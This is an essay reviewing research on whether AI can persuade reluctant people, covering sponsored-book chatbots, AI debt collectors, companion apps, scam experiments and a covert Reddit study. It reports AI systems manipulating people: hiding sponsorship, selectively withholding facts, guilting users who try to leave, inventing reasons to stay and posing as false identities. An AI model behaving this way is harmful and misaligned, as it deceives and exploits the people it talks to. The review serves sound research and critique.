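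Targets could still lose out. The researchers designed the games so that a fully informed target would prefer a third proposal, which the persuader didn't want. Persuaders therefore did best by revealing some facts and withholding others. Targets earned an average bonus of only 9 cents, compared with 55 cents for persuaders, which suggests that targets seldom found the proposal that was best for them. They reasoned well from the selected facts they were given, and persuaders didn't have to lie. The targets were more like a borrower who accepts an expensive loan because the assistant never mentions the cheap one than like someone who says no and then gives in.

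### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

For most people, shopping is the most likely place to encounter this kind of influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. A computer had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book by chance.

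| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no better on average than the others. The chatbot's persuasion therefore redirected about 34 in every 100 shoppers, compared with a chatbot that only listed the same books first. Telling people about the sponsorship made no clear difference. When the chatbot tried to hide its aim, it persuaded fewer people, but only about 15% of shoppers reported noticing any bias.

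These shoppers had not chosen a book before the chat, so the experiment tests whether a chatbot can steer an open choice rather than change a decision already made. Someone who wants a crime novel but has no title in mind isn't resisting when a chatbot recommends one.

Salvi and colleagues did, however, test whether people stood by their choices. Everyone could swap their book for $1, once before learning about the sponsorship and once after. Before the explanation, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created real interest in the sponsored books. But the result would look the same if people didn't care much which book they got, and about two thirds of them preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen.

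The second swap, offered after the explanation, tested regret much as a refund offer would. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by 1.2 points in the search group. If people were equally likely to keep sponsored and other books, only about 21% of the main persuasion group had both chosen a sponsored book and kept it until then. If all the changes came from those people, nearly a quarter of them changed their minds once they knew.

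### Why the stakes stay small

No ethics committee would let researchers talk people out of their savings or into taking a dangerous medicine to see how often it works, so Akbulut and colleagues did not invest anyone's stake in a real market in their finance task. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary purchases and excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions. The quiz-takers could miss a £10 bonus, and the shoppers could end up with a book they valued at less than a dollar. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their £1 donations were real but low-stakes, and that AI may be more or less persuasive when more is at stake.

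Small stakes probably make people easier to persuade in one respect, because resisting takes effort. Online participants often earn about £12 an hour, so spending five extra minutes to protect a £1 bonus earns them no more than five minutes of ordinary work. Taking the chatbot's word can therefore be sensible. Someone deciding what to do with £20,000 has much more reason to read the small print, wait a day and ask a relative for advice. The experiments also blocked some ways of checking claims. Participants in the policy task could not leave their browser window to look up the campaign groups, and the quiz-takers were not allowed to search the web.

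Other restrictions make the experiments less dangerous than real life. Many people face large decisions when they are ill, lonely or short of money, and researchers try hardest to protect these people. A swindler can also choose his targets, threaten them and return every day for a month, while a research chatbot gets one conversation with a stranger. Akbulut and colleagues restrained their model when it talked to real people. They could let it behave more aggressively with simulated participants, and there manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of its replies, about twice the rate with real participants, though the simulated people also behaved differently.

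These biases run in opposite directions, so nobody can correct for them just by lowering or raising the results. The finance task found a 30-point effect, but the share of cautious savers an AI could move into a risky fund might be lower or higher than 30 in every hundred. The experiments are better for comparing methods under the same conditions, such as a conversation with a set of cards, or a hidden aim with an honest one. Those comparisons might also change if the stakes were higher.

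Researchers could vary the stakes without harming anyone by randomly giving participants a bonus of, say, 50p, £5 or £50 before they talk to the same chatbot about the same investment. If the chatbot's effect shrank steadily as the bonus grew, that would be some reason to expect less persuasion when thousands of pounds are at risk. None of these experiments did this, and even one that did would leave a large gap, because losing a bonus received ten minutes ago is not like losing rent money. Evidence about losses that large has to come from persuasion attempts that researchers did not stage.

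## People who resist in real life: debtors, scam targets and users who say goodbye

In their ordinary work, debt collectors try to get money that people would rather keep. Someone who has missed a loan payment has more at stake than a survey participant with a £1 bonus, and is often more reluctant to part with the money. When a Chinese lender had an AI phone such borrowers, the AI collected less than human callers did. The experiments on users who say goodbye to a companion app and on targets of romance scams measured something different, although both groups also seem like obvious examples of unwilling people.

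### Phoning people who have not paid

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the calls of a large online lender whose customers are mostly under 30. On the first day after a missed payment, the lender only sends reminders by text and through its app. It starts phoning on the second day, so the people it calls have already had a reminder and still not paid.

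The main experiment covered 147,424 debts of people who were late for the second time. The lender randomly assigned half of the debts to human callers throughout, and the other half to an AI caller from the second to the fifth day and to humans after that.

| Days since the due date | Repaid, AI first and then humans | Repaid, humans throughout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 8.8 pp |
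| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 12.1 pp |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 2.3 pp |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 0.8 pp |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.7 pp |

The percentages are shares of the overdue sum, with later payments counted slightly less because the lender had to wait for them. The differences are adjusted for the month, so they don't always equal one percentage minus the other. With so many debts, chance can't explain the gap on the fifth day. The human callers then closed most of the gap within a week, but a small difference remained a year later.

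A second comparison shows what happens when the AI keeps a case. The lender leaves almost all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less with the AI, while humans take over larger ones by the sixth day. Borrowers who owe 299 yuan should be much like borrowers who owe 301, so a jump in repayment at the threshold is probably due to the callers. Using about a million small debts, Choi and colleagues found that the AI had collected 9 points less than humans after a month and 5 points less after a year. The long-run gap was largest among borrowers with low credit scores and only about 2 points among those with high scores. People with good credit may have needed little more than a reminder, which an AI can give. The AI therefore seems to have done worst where persuasion was hardest, although a low score may mean that a borrower is short of money rather than unwilling to pay.

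Neither comparison had a group that received no calls. Many of the borrowers who paid after an AI call would have paid anyway, so we can't calculate the AI's net effect on repayment, only how far it fell short of human callers.

It is also unclear how many of these borrowers were refusing to pay. Some had forgotten, some believed they had already paid, and some had no money. Both the human and AI callers also warned of damaged credit records and further collection measures, which is closer to coercion than anything in the donation experiments. But the borrowers did owe the money, and paying spared them late fees, so getting a reluctant borrower to pay isn't necessarily manipulation.

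### Promises made to a machine

All the callers tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. Choi and colleagues compared the first call each borrower answered on the second day.

| First answered call | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to pay | 44% | 65% |
| Paid the same day after promising | 34% | 54% |
| Paid the same day without promising | 22% | 28% |
| Paid the same day, all borrowers | 27% | 45% |

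The AI got fewer promises, and borrowers broke a larger share of them. The broken promises seem to matter more than the missing ones. If the AI had got as many promises as the humans but borrowers had kept them at the same low rate, about 30% of borrowers would have paid that day instead of the actual 27%. If it had got no more promises but its borrowers had paid at the rates of those who talked to a human, about 39% would have paid.

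A promise to the AI meant paying that day, while a promise to a human could mean paying by the end of the next day. That should have made same-day payment less common after a promise to a human, yet it was more common. The AI also recorded some promises that borrowers hadn't made. A research assistant read 100 transcripts that the AI had marked as promises and found a promise in only 84. If the borrowers who were wrongly marked paid as rarely as people who made no promise, the true payment rate after promises to the AI would be about 37%, still far below the 54% for promises to a human.

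Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding than one to a person. Someone who breaks a promise to a person lets them down and may have to explain why when they call again. Earlier research cited in their paper suggests that people feel they owe machines less and mind less about behaving badly in front of one. The AI's voice was easy to recognise as synthetic, so borrowers knew they were making promises to a machine.

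The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Borrowers chose whether to promise, so those who promised an AI may have differed from those who promised a human. Some may have said yes to the AI just to end the call quickly. Human callers also followed up on promises sooner, typically after about an hour and a half, while the AI took more than three and a half hours. The AI was also poor at conversation. Its calls lasted 28 seconds on average, against 47 for humans, even though borrowers were no more likely to hang up on it in the first ten seconds.

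A 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues, which Choi and colleagues describe, is better evidence that it matters whether people know they are talking to a machine. An AI caller offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal and did as well as proficient human salespeople. When it began by disclosing that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80%. The experiment involved a sale rather than a demand for payment, but only the disclosure differed between the two cases.

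The damage outlasted the AI calls. Borrowers who had received a few days of AI calls were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment than those called only by humans, and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Borrowers whose first call came from a human at a weekend, or from an inexperienced human caller, also paid less at first, but they caught up within days. Perhaps people resent a lender that has a machine call them, or conclude that the lender isn't serious. Choi and colleagues caution that even their least effective human callers did much better than the AI, so a human as ineffective as the AI might do the same lasting harm.

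These results come from an old system. The lender introduced it in 2018, and the borrowers in these comparisons fell behind between April 2021 and November 2022, before chatbots like ChatGPT were in common use. The AI sorted whatever a borrower said into one of seven categories, such as "agrees to pay" or "claims to have paid already", and answered from scripts. Upgrades during that period mainly improved its speech recognition, and the best of them added only 3 percentage points to repayment by the fifth day. A current language model could hold a far better conversation, so the results are a poor guide to how much money today's AI would collect, though they may be a better guide to how people treat a caller they know to be a machine.

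### Users who say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or partners. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to a chatbot at all. People did so in 11% to 23% of conversations across three sets of real chats, and more often in longer ones.

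The researchers then audited six popular apps. They ran 200 conversations on each, having a language model play the user for four exchanges, then sending a goodbye and recording the app's reply. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative by the researchers' criteria. The app might complain that the user was leaving too soon, claim to need the user or act as though the user couldn't leave. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, gave no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to about 31%.

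The audit shows how often apps try these tactics, but its users were simulated. To test whether the tactics work on people, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. After the chat, each person sent a goodbye and was randomly assigned either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

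| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100, separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acts as if it is physically stopping the user | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
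| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is large because people hardly did anything after a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply kept the average person for an extra 82 seconds.

People can spend more time in a chat without wanting to stay. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had written back after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and some were angry. Someone who types "no, I really have to go" adds to the engagement figures while still refusing. Greater enjoyment didn't explain the extra time either. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint about one more thing raised curiosity but didn't change how much people expected to enjoy continuing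 the chat.

In the conversations the researchers read, everyone who wrote back after the hint showed some interest in what the chatbot had to say. Those people had changed their minds about leaving, at least for a minute. That seems harmless if the chatbot has something worth hearing, but the chatbot is deceiving them if it invents a reason to stay because they are leaving. People also punished this tactic least, since it made them no more likely to say they would quit the app, although they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

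The experiments are also limited as evidence on unwilling people, because the researchers told participants to say goodbye and some may have been happy to go on. A person with a train to catch would probably leave faster, while a lonely user who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it much harder to go. The audit used real apps with simulated users, and the experiments used real people who were told to say goodbye, so neither observed someone who wanted to leave a real app. The companies have the records to study this, including whether users who stayed came back the next day.

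### Scam targets who trust a false friend

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend or court someone online for weeks before steering them to a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could do the befriending. Volunteers texted with two partners for seven days, believing both were people. One was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an AI built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

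The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the humans with 18%. Volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it most of their messages.

Only 22 people completed the week, so these percentages represent about ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. Since everyone received both requests, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If just one person installed only the human's, that figure rises to 7%. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game for the human and a productivity tool for the AI, and some people would prefer a productivity tool whoever recommended it. A fair test would assign the apps to the partners at random. The human partners were also not professional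 scammers, and Gressel and colleagues think that real scammers would do better.

The result suggests that an AI can win a stranger's trust over a week of messages, which matters a great deal for fraud. It provides little evidence about whether an AI can overcome a refusal, because nobody had refused. Installing a free app that a friend recommends is ordinary, and some people would have done it without the week of messages.

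Real victims, too, are usually deceived rather than unwilling. Suppose a man meets a woman online, comes to trust her and puts £5,000 into an investment she recommends. She has no objection to overcome, because he wants to invest with a knowledgeable friend and doesn't know that the friend and the investment are both fake. He would refuse if he knew, like the borrower whom an assistant steers to an expensive loan. He becomes an unwilling target only when the scammers press him for more money after he grows suspicious or tries to withdraw what he put in.

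Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. The interviews suggest that scammers soon drop people who keep expressing doubts and concentrate on those who respond warmly. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported the use of AI in daily work, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. But senior human staff still handled the final stage, when the scammers ask for large sums and victims begin to resist. AI could therefore make this kind of fraud much more common just by finding and befriending more trusting people, even if it were bad at persuading those who firmly refuse.

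### ChangeMyView, where people ask for an argument

Users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even partly, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had AI accounts reply to 1,061 posts. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their short summary, reports that 17% of the AI's standard replies earned a delta, compared with 18% of replies tailored to the poster's personal details and 9% of replies from a model trained on the forum's style. Ordinary users earned a delta for 3% of their replies.

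The people who posted on the forum held the opposite view, so they were opponents by the definition used here. But they had asked to hear the other side, in a place that rewards people for changing their minds. Success there is therefore weak evidence about people who would rather be left alone, such as debtors who don't answer the phone.

The comparison with humans also has weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI reply, but not to human replies. The 3% figure for humans includes hasty comments from anyone who chose to join in, while the AI wrote 16 drafts for each post and submitted the one that another model ranked best. The standard AI replies still did better than about 98% of individual users who comment often, so hasty comments can't account for the whole gap. The researchers also left out posts that users later deleted, which were more than half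 of the total. The Decoder counts 137 deltas from 1,783 comments over the whole experiment, or about 8%.

Some of the AI's success may have come from lies about who was writing. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some readers may have given way out of respect for the experience these accounts claimed, but the results don't show how often that happened.

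None of the users had agreed to take part, as critics quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) objected. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, and the team decided not to publish the full results. The lack of consent is a serious wrong in itself and also makes the evidence less useful, because the researchers couldn't ask users how firmly they had held their views beforehand or whether the change lasted, and other scientists have no full paper to check.

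### Why canvassers lost and debt collectors won

The four cases differ in almost everything that affects how easily people give way.

| Case | Kind of unwillingness | What people did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late borrowers | Had not paid after a reminder, for various reasons | Repaid a debt | Human callers | 12.1 pp less repaid by day 5, 0.7 pp less after a year |
| Companion users | Wanting to end the contact, though on instruction | Stayed and sent messages | Neutral goodbye | 42 to 98 seconds, against 16 |
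| Scam volunteers | None recorded; deceived about their partner | Installed a harmless app | Trained university staff | 46% against 18% |
| ChangeMyView posters | Opposed, but asking for counterarguments | Awarded a delta, which is close to a stated outcome | Ordinary users' replies, not randomised | 9% to 18%, against 3% |

Only the borrowers gave up much money, and theirs is the only case in which the AI did worse than humans. In the Save the Children experiment, an AI did better than professional canvassers, who, like debt collectors, ask strangers for money. The two cases differed in more than how strongly people resisted, so they don't show that AI fails once people truly resist.

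The AI that beat the canvassers was about four years newer than the lender's and wrote its own replies. The canvassers also had to type, while the debt collectors were doing their usual job on the phone, and their pay depended on how much they collected. Either difference could be enough to reverse the result.

The requests also called for different skills. Someone deciding whether to donate part of a bonus may know little about the charity, and an AI can quickly tell her what her money would do. A late borrower already knows what he owes. If he would rather pay next week, more facts won't help much, but a person who expects an answer, remembers it and calls back might. In conversations about opinions, people's sense that there is little point in arguing with a machine may even help the AI, as Tomaino suggests. The same detachment would hinder an AI caller that needs the other person to feel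 obliged.

The goodbye experiments count somewhat against this explanation. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and many were still polite to it when it behaved badly, so people feel some social obligations towards machines. But being polite to a chatbot takes no effort, and the obligation people feel may be far too weak to get them to make a loan payment.

A lender could test this by randomly assigning late borrowers to human callers, the old scripted system or a current language model, with both AI systems telling borrowers that they are machines. If borrowers kept about as many promises to the new model as to the humans, the old system probably failed because it was clumsy. If the new model talked as well as the humans but borrowers still broke their promises to it more often, the more likely reason would be that they knew it was a machine.

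## From paid experiments to ordinary life

The Chinese lender already had its borrowers' phone numbers and a reason to call. Most persuaders have to get people's attention first, and an unwilling person can ignore the advert, close the chat or hang up. Researchers avoid this problem by paying participants to have the conversation. So before we apply an experimental result to ordinary life, we need to ask what would differ, and whether each difference would make the AI more or less effective.

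| What to check | Most experiments | Ordinary life | The experimental estimate is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Researchers pay people to talk | Most people ignore the invitation | Much too high |
| Dropout | A few people leave, and the analysis may omit them | Anyone can leave at any time | Slightly too high |
| Duration | Researchers measure the outcome within minutes | A vote or payment may be weeks away | Too high |
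| Competing messages | People hear one side | Opponents reply | Too high for elections, less so for fraud |
| Disclosure | People may not know they are talking to an AI | They may find out | Too high if they then leave |
| Repeated contact | One short chat with a stranger | Months with a familiar assistant | Too low, unless repetition annoys people |
| Personal knowledge | The AI knows little about the person | It may have a long history of chats | Too low |
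| Age of the model | Often a year or more old | The latest version | Too low |
| Voice | Typed text | Phone calls as well | Wrong in an unknown direction |
| Country | Mostly the UK and the US | Anywhere | Wrong in an unknown direction |

### Getting people to talk

A message can only persuade people who receive it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that almost all research on political persuasion by AI measures only whether people accept a message, not whether they would receive it. In their survey experiments, on topics such as college fees for undocumented immigrants, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate. They then advertised a chatbot through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to see how many people would talk to it.

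The advert reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything, or about one for every 264 accounts. A second advert offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 248 took part, and in 59% of their conversations the user wrote nothing. Only 73 people, less than 1% of those who saw the advert, wrote at least two messages.

Unwilling people are probably even harder to reach. Someone who has already decided against a policy or a charity has little reason to spend ten minutes hearing the case for it, although some people enjoy an argument.

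Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* were freer to leave than most, because they earned their fee after two turns. They stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, so many people seem to find these conversations interesting once they start. But they had all signed up for a paid survey. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, the researchers say that the sustained engagement that makes AI most persuasive may be among the hardest things to achieve in the real world.

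Dropout in paid experiments is much smaller, but it can still make a chatbot look more persuasive than it is. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, 2.9% of the people assigned to a chat about transgender rights gave no final answer, compared with 0.1% of those assigned to an unrelated video. The chatbot raised support by 6.0 percentage points, but the true effect could be up to about three points smaller if everyone who left the chat would have declined to support the policy. Hackenburg and colleagues lost 4.0% and 2.9% of participants after assignment in their petition experiments, which matters less because the effects were larger, at 12.8 and 19.7 points.

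### From a million contacts to 160 people

Suppose a campaign sends a million people an invitation to chat, and 2% accept. One in ten of those who accept has already refused the campaign's request, and the chatbot's net conversion among refusers is 8%. The number of people it wins over is:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 160

Applying the 8% to everyone contacted would give 80,000, which is 500 times too many. The assumption that 2% will talk is also generous. At the rate Chen and colleagues got with their unpaid advert, the campaign would win over about 30 people.

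Refusers may be much more common among the people contacted than among those who talk. If 300,000 of the million people contacted would refuse the request, and only 2,000 of them talked to the chatbot, then winning over 8% of those 2,000 means winning over about one in 1,900 of all refusers. The 2,000 may also differ from refusers in a paid experiment. The 8% could be too low for them if they are more curious, or too high if they came to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues give a similar warning about their participants, who had all chosen to take part.

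Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that exposure usually matters more than persuasiveness because it varies much more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times as persuasive as an average one. In the invented campaign, a chatbot twice as persuasive would persuade 320 people. The original chatbot would persuade 3,200 if 40% of people talked to it instead of 2% and the share of refusers among them stayed the same.

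This argument is reassuring about a campaign that has to recruit strangers, but not about a company whose assistant people already use every day. Simon is right that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, but such a company already has their attention. If all 300,000 refusers talked to the chatbot and it persuaded 8%, it would win over 24,000 people.

Persuading a small number of people can also do serious harm. Winning over 160 people would hardly affect a national election, but a fraudster who took £5,000 from each of them would make £800,000.

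Recruitment costs money as well. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. The chatbot's advantage depends on their assumption that it would be as effective outside the survey as in it, while an advert would keep only 1% of its effect. That 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. With the median, the advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, so their figures are a poor basis for saying that AI persuasion is cheaper.

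### How long the effect lasts

| Experiment | Time since the chat | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| *Levers*, opinions | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, average opinion on benefits for immigrant students | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, share of people who supported lower college fees | 5 weeks | 45% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
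| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | 4.5 months | None detectable |

These shares are approximate. Chen and colleagues followed up with only about two thirds of their participants, and the table compares the later effect on those people with the earlier effect on everyone. The 14% could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%.

The effects don't seem to fade at a steady rate. About 60% of the effect in the *Levers* experiments disappeared within a month. If it kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained after five to ten months. Perhaps people soon forget most of what a chatbot told them but remember the one or two points that mattered to them. The experiments used different models and topics, so this is only a guess.

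The AI's effect did not fade faster than that of human persuaders, although Hackenburg and colleagues had thought it might because the AI's long, rapid messages left people less time to examine the arguments. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 points, so about 5% of it remained.

We also can't tell from an average how many converted opponents stayed converted. Suppose a woman starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 and rises to 55 after the chat, so she counts as a convert. If she keeps 40% of that change, she ends at 46 and is an opponent again. If everyone keeps 40% of their change, 40% of the average effect survives. The average would be the same if 40% of the converts kept their new view completely and the others went back to their old one.

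Chen and colleagues came close to measuring this, but in two separate experiments. In the first, they contacted people again after five weeks. In the second, they separately analysed people who had opposed the position. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot raised the share of these opponents who ended up supporting the position by 7.1 percentage points on transgender rights, 10.5 on keeping the minimum wage unchanged and 16.9 on college fees. The 95% intervals extend three to five points either side of these estimates.

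These figures are valuable because they are net conversions, which few experiments report. But they measure views just after the chat, and there seems to be no published figure for how many converted opponents were still supporters weeks later. If conversions on college fees faded as fast as support did in the first experiment, between seven and eight of the 17 points would be left after five weeks. They might fade faster, since opponents often go back to friends and news sources that share their old view.

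### Repeated contact, personal knowledge and voice

Experiments might also underestimate what AI can do, because most give it only one short chat with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people often persuade each other within existing relationships, as friends or as doctor and patient. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. The week-long scam experiment fits this, but its participants had not refused anything.

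In the best evidence on months of contact, however, Kalla's covert political chatbot had little effect over eight weeks. It argued only when the subject came up naturally, so some people may have heard few arguments. The result is reassuring about an assistant that occasionally slips in a political remark, but it is weaker evidence about a companion that brings up the same request every night.

Repeated persuasion can backfire on people who start out hostile, although people often assume that its effects add up. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers and commentators have generally accepted this assumption about partisan media. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly read messages about climate change. Those who already distrusted scientific authority found the messages harder to understand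 and more tiring as they went on, and became less likely to support climate action, while those who trusted it became more supportive. Unlike those messages, a chatbot could change its argument when the last one failed, but someone who has already refused several times may find a new argument just as tiring.

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing personal details helps a persuader. Tailoring made little difference in the *Levers* experiments or on Reddit, but in the game with policy proposals, o3 did much better when it could see what its targets valued. The kind of information may explain the difference. Knowing that a man worries about his daughter's rent may help a persuader understand why he won't take out a loan far more than knowing his age and politics. An assistant with a year of his conversations could know such things, but researchers have seldom given a persuader nearly that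 much information.

Models also improve faster than researchers can publish. Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which only matched a recorded human, whereas the newer models in the Hackenburg experiments beat expert debaters. The human opponents also differed, so better models may explain only part of the difference in results. Simon notes that in the *Levers* experiments, extra training for persuasiveness mattered more than the model's size. A determined campaign might therefore build a model more persuasive than the ordinary chatbots in most experiments.

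The main evidence on voice comes from the Chinese lender's calls, which used a scripted system with an obviously synthetic voice. A natural voice might sound warmer than text, and people might feel ruder cutting it off, but it might also annoy those who never wanted the call. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and no experiment seems to have tested a current voice model on people who had refused a request.

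### Telling people that it is an AI

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself to some participants, chosen at random, as an AI called Claude and to others as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso. The average difference in persuasion between the two introductions was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with an interval of about 0.06 points either side. The chatbot's total effect was 0.36 points, so identifying itself as an AI probably reduced that effect by less than a fifth.

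In Luo's experiment, an AI phoned borrowers about renewing a loan, and the same disclosure cut its success by 80%. The borrowers could hang up, while Chen's participants were being paid to finish the survey. Disclosure may therefore affect whether people stay more than how they respond to the arguments. If so, it would barely change the 8% in the invented campaign but could sharply reduce the 2% who talk.

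Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that in most experiments participants have to see the message, and researchers never ask whether they consider AI outreach legitimate. A voter might accept a chatbot's argument about taxes and still think worse of the party that sent it. If researchers asked only about taxes, they would count this as a success for the party.

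Telling people that they are talking to an AI also doesn't tell them what its goal is. A shopper may know that a chatbot recommended her book but not that a publisher paid for the recommendation. In the book experiment, even a warning about sponsorship made no clear difference, so labels may do little to protect people who have already started talking to a chatbot.

### When the other side answers

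In most persuasion experiments, people hear only one side. In an election, a voter who has just talked to one candidate's chatbot may then see the rival's advert or talk to a relative who dislikes both candidates. Suppose each candidate's chatbot can move voters by four points. If everyone talks to both, the two effects may roughly cancel out, even though each chatbot works as well as it did in the experiment.

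This competition may be one reason real campaigns achieve so little. Chen and colleagues cite a review by Kalla and David Broockman of 49 field experiments, which found minimal persuasive effects from campaign contact in American general elections. Competition is probably not the only reason, since many people also ignore the campaigns.

Many private decisions attract fewer competing messages than elections do. Nobody campaigns against Save the Children, and a man who thinks he has found love online may not tell anyone who would warn him. Results on elections could therefore overstate AI's danger to democracy, while results on purchases or scams need less correction for competing messages.

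The effect also varies by country, and we can't know in advance whether it will be larger or smaller in a new one. The chatbots tested by Lin and colleagues moved opponents about two and a half times as far in Canada and Poland as in the US, so a prediction for Canada based on the American result would have been far too low.

### What an average of seven studies can tell us

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven experiments that directly compared AI with human persuaders and met its inclusion criteria. Across 12 results from 17,422 people, AI and humans were almost equally persuasive on average.

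They measured the difference with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of people's answers. The pooled value was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 25, this would be an advantage of half a point for the AI.

The pooled figure shows only that neither AI nor human persuaders beat the other, so AI could still have an effect compared with no persuasion. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, one of the seven studies, the chatbot and the human video each raised support for lower college fees by about 16 percentage points.

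Hölbling and colleagues also estimate that real differences between the studies, rather than chance, account for about 76% of the variation in results. Some studies measured opinions, one counted answers in the quiz where a persuader argued for right or wrong options, and another asked people how persuasive a vaccination message seemed. Chen and colleagues note that messages people rate as persuasive are often no better than others at changing minds, so that last measure is a poor substitute for persuasion.

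Another problem is that some of the models are old. The search ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released by 2022. In seven of the 12, people read a single message and couldn't reply. Nearly half of all participants were in the study by Chen and colleagues, and only one of the seven pooled studies tested personalised arguments. An average of such different experiments is a poor guide to how well a current chatbot would persuade people in conversation, and it doesn't separate out people who had refused or started out opposed.

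Hölbling and colleagues tried to adjust for the type of model, the topic and whether people could reply. After the adjustment, conversation looked much more persuasive than a single message, but the GPT-3 models also looked more persuasive than GPT-4. The second finding is hard to believe and probably shows that 12 results are too few to adjust for so many differences at once, as the researchers warn.

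### The objection from communication research

Some communication researchers think the usual trial misses much of what persuasion is. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) objects to treating a conversation as a dose of argument followed by a change of opinion. The same reply may sound like expert advice to one person and a company script to another, depending on what each believes about AI. A survey before and after a single chat won't reveal these differences or show how people's views develop over time.

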